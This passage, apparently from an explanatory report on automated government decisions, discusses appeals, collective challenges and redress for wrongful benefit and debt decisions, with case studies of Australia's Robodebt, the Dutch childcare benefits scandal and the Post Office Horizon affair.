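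### Objections to relying on appeals

Individual rights are least useful to people who are ill, poor or unable to understand an official letter. Better hearings alone would not have helped the people in Michigan who never appealed their fraud penalties. Some protections work even if the person does nothing. An agency can send certain cases to an independent reviewer automatically, as Medicare Advantage does with rejected appeals. It can also accept the burden of proving a debt before collecting any money.

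People can also abuse suspensive effect by appealing only to keep receiving payments. Suppose an office stops 1,000 people's payments a year, 50 of them wrongly. Each person gets £800 a month, and an appeal takes three months. If everyone appeals, the office pays £2.28 million to the 950 who weren't entitled, and it may not recover much of that. If appeals catch all 50 mistakes, and each would have done the £50,000 of irreversible harm assumed earlier, continuing payments during appeals prevents £2.5 million of harm. That is only slightly more than the cost, but the office could cut the cost to £760,000 by deciding appeals in one month.

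Each appeal can delay other people's. A tribunal that decides 100 cases a week and receives 120 will have 1,040 waiting after a year, or more than ten weeks' work. It can reduce the harm by hearing people with the shortest correction window first, so that someone facing eviction doesn't wait behind someone disputing a debt she has already paid. Officials may also respond to appeals by making the first decision more slowly. Justice Hugo Black warned in his dissent in *Goldberg* that the government would investigate applicants for longer if it couldn't easily stop their payments later.

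Caputo makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that US administrative law has added so many procedures to make decisions easier to review that government as a whole has become harder to understand. The procedures also cause delay and lead officials to produce paperwork to defend themselves in court. He thinks AI could help courts and the public search large records cheaply. That might also help someone find the error in her own file, if she checks what the AI tells her.

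### Challenging decisions together

When one faulty rule harms many people, they can often contest it as a group even if none of them could do so alone. If an expert examination of the software costs £200,000, nobody will pay for it to dispute a £5,000 debt, but 500 people can share the cost at £400 each. A group action by 555 sub-postmasters led to a High Court judgment in December 2019 that faults in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, but legal costs consumed most of the settlement.

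A group can also find evidence that no single case contains. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer deferred to the software. But experts could examine the times recorded for many decisions, and if a reviewer approved 300 refusals in an hour, she can't have read the files.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI and other algorithms. Affected individuals usually acted after an immediate personal loss, whereas public-interest groups could also challenge harms spread across many people. Institutions often resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting challenges or making small concessions that gained them time. Successes were often partial or reversible. A regulator's victory may achieve little if the regulator can't enforce the result. Clearview AI hasn't complied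 with GDPR fines and has no assets in the EU that regulators could seize. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the study can't show how often challenges succeed.

In 2020, for example, the UK cancelled exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to help set A-level grades, which determine university places. After students protested, the government withdrew the algorithm's grades within days of publishing them. Universities could have filled their places before individual appeals were decided.

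Collective challenges work best against an error that many people share. The woman who needs a car would still need to see her own file, because a campaign against the bank's scoring model wouldn't remove another person's debt from it.

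## How much can be repaired afterwards?

Winning an appeal establishes that a decision was wrong, but it doesn't repair the damage. The benefits claimant in the first example lost her flat after she was wrongly flagged for fraud. Once the office admits its mistake, it can offer her several forms of redress.

| Form of redress | What it could do for her | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Return the withheld payments with interest | The loss of the flat |
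| Compensation | Pay for the move, a higher rent and her distress | Anything that money can't make up for |
| Correction of records | Remove the fraud flag so it can't count against her again | Refusals it has already caused |
| Restoration | Give her back the same flat | The months she lived elsewhere |
| Acknowledgement | Tell her, and anyone who believed the accusation, that the office was at fault | Her material losses |

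Refunding a wrongly collected debt is enough only if collecting it caused no other loss. No form of redress can make up for a death, though compensation can cover the loss of a flat that can be replaced.

### What Australia has paid

Most of the redress for Robodebt has gone towards refunding or cancelling the debts, and much less towards compensating people for the harm the debts caused. The government settled a class action in 2020. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* breaks this first settlement down into more than A$720 million in refunds, A$400 million in demands that the government dropped, and A$112 million in compensation. The compensation averaged A$280 per person for about 400,000 people.

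After the Royal Commission reported, the law firm Gordon Legal appealed, arguing that new evidence showed senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The government then agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. This brings compensation for harm to A$587 million, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts.

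SBS News' *$548.5 million* cites Gordon Legal's figure of more than A$2.4 billion for the total redress, about a quarter of which is compensation. The total is less certain than the compensation figures, because SBS News values the first settlement at A$1.8 billion, while TRT World's figures add up to about A$1.2 billion. The two outlets probably count cancelled debts differently.

Only people who registered by May 2026 can share in the new money. The average payment would be A$1,008 if all 471,000 eligible people had registered, or A$4,750 if 100,000 had. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but anyone who wants an individual assessment of their losses must wait until at least mid-2028. Felicity de Somerville (Felicity Button in SBS News) lost her money in September 2017, so she would have waited at least nine years for a fixed payment, or nearly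 eleven for an individually assessed one.

The settlement also ended the claim that officials had knowingly misused their powers, so no court will rule on it. Christopher Rudge, a lecturer in welfare law, told SBS News that the settlement was "accountability avoided". The anti-corruption commission found two officials corrupt but did not refer them to prosecutors, and Canberra Daily reports that the police and public service investigations have ended. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

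### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch government promised parents money, debt cancellation, and help with housing, work and care, but it badly underestimated how many people would apply. *Minder beloven, meer doen* (Van Dam, Dortmans and Sibma, 2025) traces how the expected number of recipients grew from 287 in November 2019 to about 1,800 and then 20,000 in March 2020. By the end of 2023, nearly 70,000 people had applied. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims and paid them over €40,000 each on average.

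In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every parent who passed a brief initial check. Parents with larger losses would get the difference later, and those with smaller losses could keep the full amount. This was generous to the roughly 60% of recognised parents who had lost less than €30,000. Van Dam and colleagues found that the government was not generous to parents with larger losses. Officials asked them for too much evidence, ran too many checks and sometimes paid too little.

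Parents who wanted compensation for a lost home or job had to choose among five routes, which used three different sets of rules. In January 2025 the main routes were completing about 130 cases a month. At that pace, the roughly 24,000 expected cases would have taken more than 15 years. Legal deadlines made the delays worse, because staff who dealt with complaints about missed deadlines had less time for the applications. The government also budgeted €115 million over two years for penalties on late decisions.

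By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed compensation for additional losses, and 3,300 had received it. The government had opened a simpler route and asked 9,000 parents in the slowest queue to switch to it, because clearing that queue would have taken another 15 years.

One measure meant to protect parents left some of them deeper in debt. From 2021, about 100,000 people could stop paying what they owed the tax authority and the benefits service. Metro's *Toeslagenouders opnieuw in de problemen door betaalpauze, moeten schulden alsnog betalen* (2026) reports that many did not realise they would have to pay later. The government cancelled most of the older debts of recognised victims, but not debts from 2021 onwards. When it began collecting again, one parent found she owed about €100,000.

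### Children who did not return home

Since April 2022 a government-funded Support Team has helped parents whose children went into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that courts have placed more than 3,500 children of affected parents in care since 2005, and that an estimated 5% have returned, which would be about 175 children. Many of the others are now adults, so they are not all still in care.

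NL Times' *First two children taken from parents during child benefits scandal return home* reports that the team's first two cases ended in reunions, but that one of its members said others would not because some children had been apart from their parents for too long. Reunification can also take so long that older children reach adulthood first.

Nora Deceuninck went into foster care at three months old, while her parents were in financial trouble. She and her sister were meant to stay only until their parents had sorted out their affairs. After the scandal came to light, and after many legal proceedings, their parents regained custody. By then the girls had built a life with their foster family, and they did not go home at once. Nora returned in 2026, at age 12, after 11 years and 9 months away. After that long, a reunion can separate a child from people she regards as family.

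In the Kabinet's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen* (2025), a letter to parliament, ministers acknowledged that the state's actions had caused these children additional suffering and promised to prepare an apology. They planned specific help with education and mental health, but no compensation scheme like the one for parents. Affected children can already get up to €10,000 under a separate scheme.

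In addition to a general apology, Nora wants an independent body to establish whether the benefits affair led to her placement. EenVandaag reports that there will be no individual reviews for now, although the responsible minister says she has not made a final decision. Reviews might not give every child an answer, because researchers for the Dutch courts concluded that they could not tell from court files how a family's problems had arisen or in what order.

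### Did the government pay the wrong people?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of about 44,000 compensated parents were not really victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the process and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If each of those 20,000 parents received at least €30,000, the payments came to at least €600 million.

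The dispute is about whether the tax authority warned parents before stopping their benefits. The government had assumed that in many cases it did not, and treated this as proof of bias. But the authority's records of the letters it sent suggest that many parents had received a warning and a chance to respond. According to NRC's sources, the ministers responsible knew about these records and blocked their use without examining them. Government auditors later found no reason to doubt the records' accuracy.

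The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said it would have to reassess every file to know how many parents it had wrongly compensated. It also said it had chosen to believe parents who reported receiving no letter because of a "widely shared assumption" that the records were incomplete. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not reclaim the money. In September, *Motie van het lid Ceulemans* (Ceulemans, 2026) proposed that the government find out how many of the compensated cases appear in the letter records.

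A court has already relied on these records in one case. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) describes a family that had received more than €690,000. Two of the children, now adults, sued for more, but the court found that the tax authority had repeatedly asked their mother for proof and had not been biased against her. Their lawyer thinks the court reasoned too hastily and expects to appeal.

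NRC's finding is serious, but a record that the authority sent a letter doesn't prove that the letter arrived or that the parent was unharmed. Someone who received three warnings could still have faced a ruinous demand under the all-or-nothing approach. The figure of 20,000 is therefore better evidence that parents did not meet the test for bias than that they suffered no injustice.

### Strict proof or generous rules?

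A government that demands strict proof before paying compensation can repeat the original injustice. A Dutch mother who lost her benefit because she couldn't find a childcare receipt would be denied compensation for the same reason. Generous rules avoid this but pay some people who were not harmed. If 70,000 people applied and 40,000 of them had been harmed, paying every applicant would include 30,000 who had not.

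| Test | Harmed people paid | Harmed people refused | Unharmed people paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants must produce old receipts | 24,000 | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| Officials accept any plausible account | 39,200 | 800 | 15,000 |
| Officials check complete records | 38,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

With payments of €30,000, the generous test gives an extra €405 million to people who were not harmed. It also reaches 15,200 more people who were. For each of them, about €27,000 goes to people who were not harmed, on top of the victim's own payment. A government that caused the harm could reasonably accept that cost. But the generous test can also hurt victims, because every extra case takes up staff time. NRC's sources said that paying the wrong people had delayed help for those who needed it.

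Australia has considered compensating people without individual proof for another unlawful method of averaging income, which it used from 1991 to 2020. The method may have affected 5.5 million debts worth about A$4.4 billion, an average of A$800 each. In 2025 the government proposed a law that would declare the old calculations valid and offer affected people A$600. It argued that recalculating every debt would cause distress and divert staff from other work. A flat payment is quick, but it gives someone with a false debt of A$5,000 the same amount as someone whose debt was correct.

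### Records made at the time

The last row of the table shows why good records help. If an agency keeps the data it used, the letters it sent, proof of delivery and any replies, officials can later check a claim without asking the person for decade-old papers. They can also answer many of the simpler questions about what the agency did. But such records can be wrong, as the Post Office's were, and they can't show everything. A benefits file, for example, won't show whether a debt ended a marriage.

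The Dutch authorities had many records but struggled to use them. Staff had to search more than 20 systems to assemble one parent's file. Parents increasingly lodged objections just to get their files, which added to the backlog. The government also couldn't identify many of the families with children in care until a temporary law let it compare tax, child protection and court data. The Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* reports that the first comparison, in 2023, found 1,819 children.

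Some evidence was out of reach for years. Blik op nieuws' *Dataomgeving Belastingdienst bleef jarenlang buiten beeld in datakluis* reports that in 2019 the tax authority moved at least 64 million unsorted files into a closed archive, and that nobody searched it for a later parliamentary inquiry. The files may contain nothing new, but their discovery has further damaged trust. Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026) reports that groups representing parents and business owners have filed a criminal complaint accusing officials of withholding evidence.

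### Correcting every copy

When an agency has already shared an error, correcting its own file does not correct the copies held elsewhere. Suppose nine other organisations hold a record of a false debt, and each has an independent 95% chance of correcting it. The chance that all nine do so is 63%. If one does not, a lender could refuse the person a loan years later, and the person may not know where the error came from. In the US, a false face match led to accusations against Kimberlee Williams in three counties, so clearing her in one would not have cleared her in the others.

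In the Dutch recovery operation, public debts were easier to trace than private ones. The recovery office told other public bodies, such as municipalities and the student finance agency, which parents it had recognised as victims. By August 2024 these bodies had cancelled about 120,000 of 127,000 public debts, worth €921 million. The office didn't know what parents owed to private companies, so parents had to list those debts themselves. Another organisation then paid the creditors and asked them to remove the debts from the national credit register. A parent who forgot to list a creditor could still have a bad credit record.

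Some records are harder to correct because they contain judgments as well as facts. Children taken into care can add their own account to their file, but the original text stays. Keeping it preserves evidence of how officials reasoned, but a care worker who reads only the original may still blame the parents for poverty that the tax authority caused.

### Does the prospect of paying deter carelessness?

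Redress could prevent future harm if officials expected to lose something when they made mistakes. A refund does little to deter them because it leaves the agency about as well off as if it had never taken the money. Compensation is an additional cost, but taxpayers pay it, often years after the officials responsible have moved on.

Even a government that cares only about its budget might risk a careless scheme. If the scheme saves £100 million and has a one-in-five chance of ending in a successful lawsuit, the lawsuit must cost more than £500 million for the government to expect to lose money. If few people complain and the chance is one in 20, it must cost more than £2 billion.

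In Australia, hundreds of millions of dollars in refunds and compensation for Robodebt were not enough to make officials check whether their software followed the law. From April 2022, after the first Robodebt settlement, another automated system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers. A new law had required officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling payments. SBS News reports that 45 more people lost their payments even after the head of the department had paused cancellations. The settlement may still have prevented other such cases.

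Liability may work better when whoever makes the mistake also pays for it. Developers' fear of being sued may explain why the chatbot in the Chinese hospital trial was cautious about drugs but not about tests.

Punishing individual officials could backfire, because a caseworker who fears blame may follow the software more closely. According to NRC's sources, Dutch politicians so feared another accusation of unfairness that they ignored evidence of wrongful payments. A government could instead charge a department's current budget whenever a random audit finds wrongful decisions. The department would then pay within months, even if nobody complained, but it might respond by cutting services to the same people.
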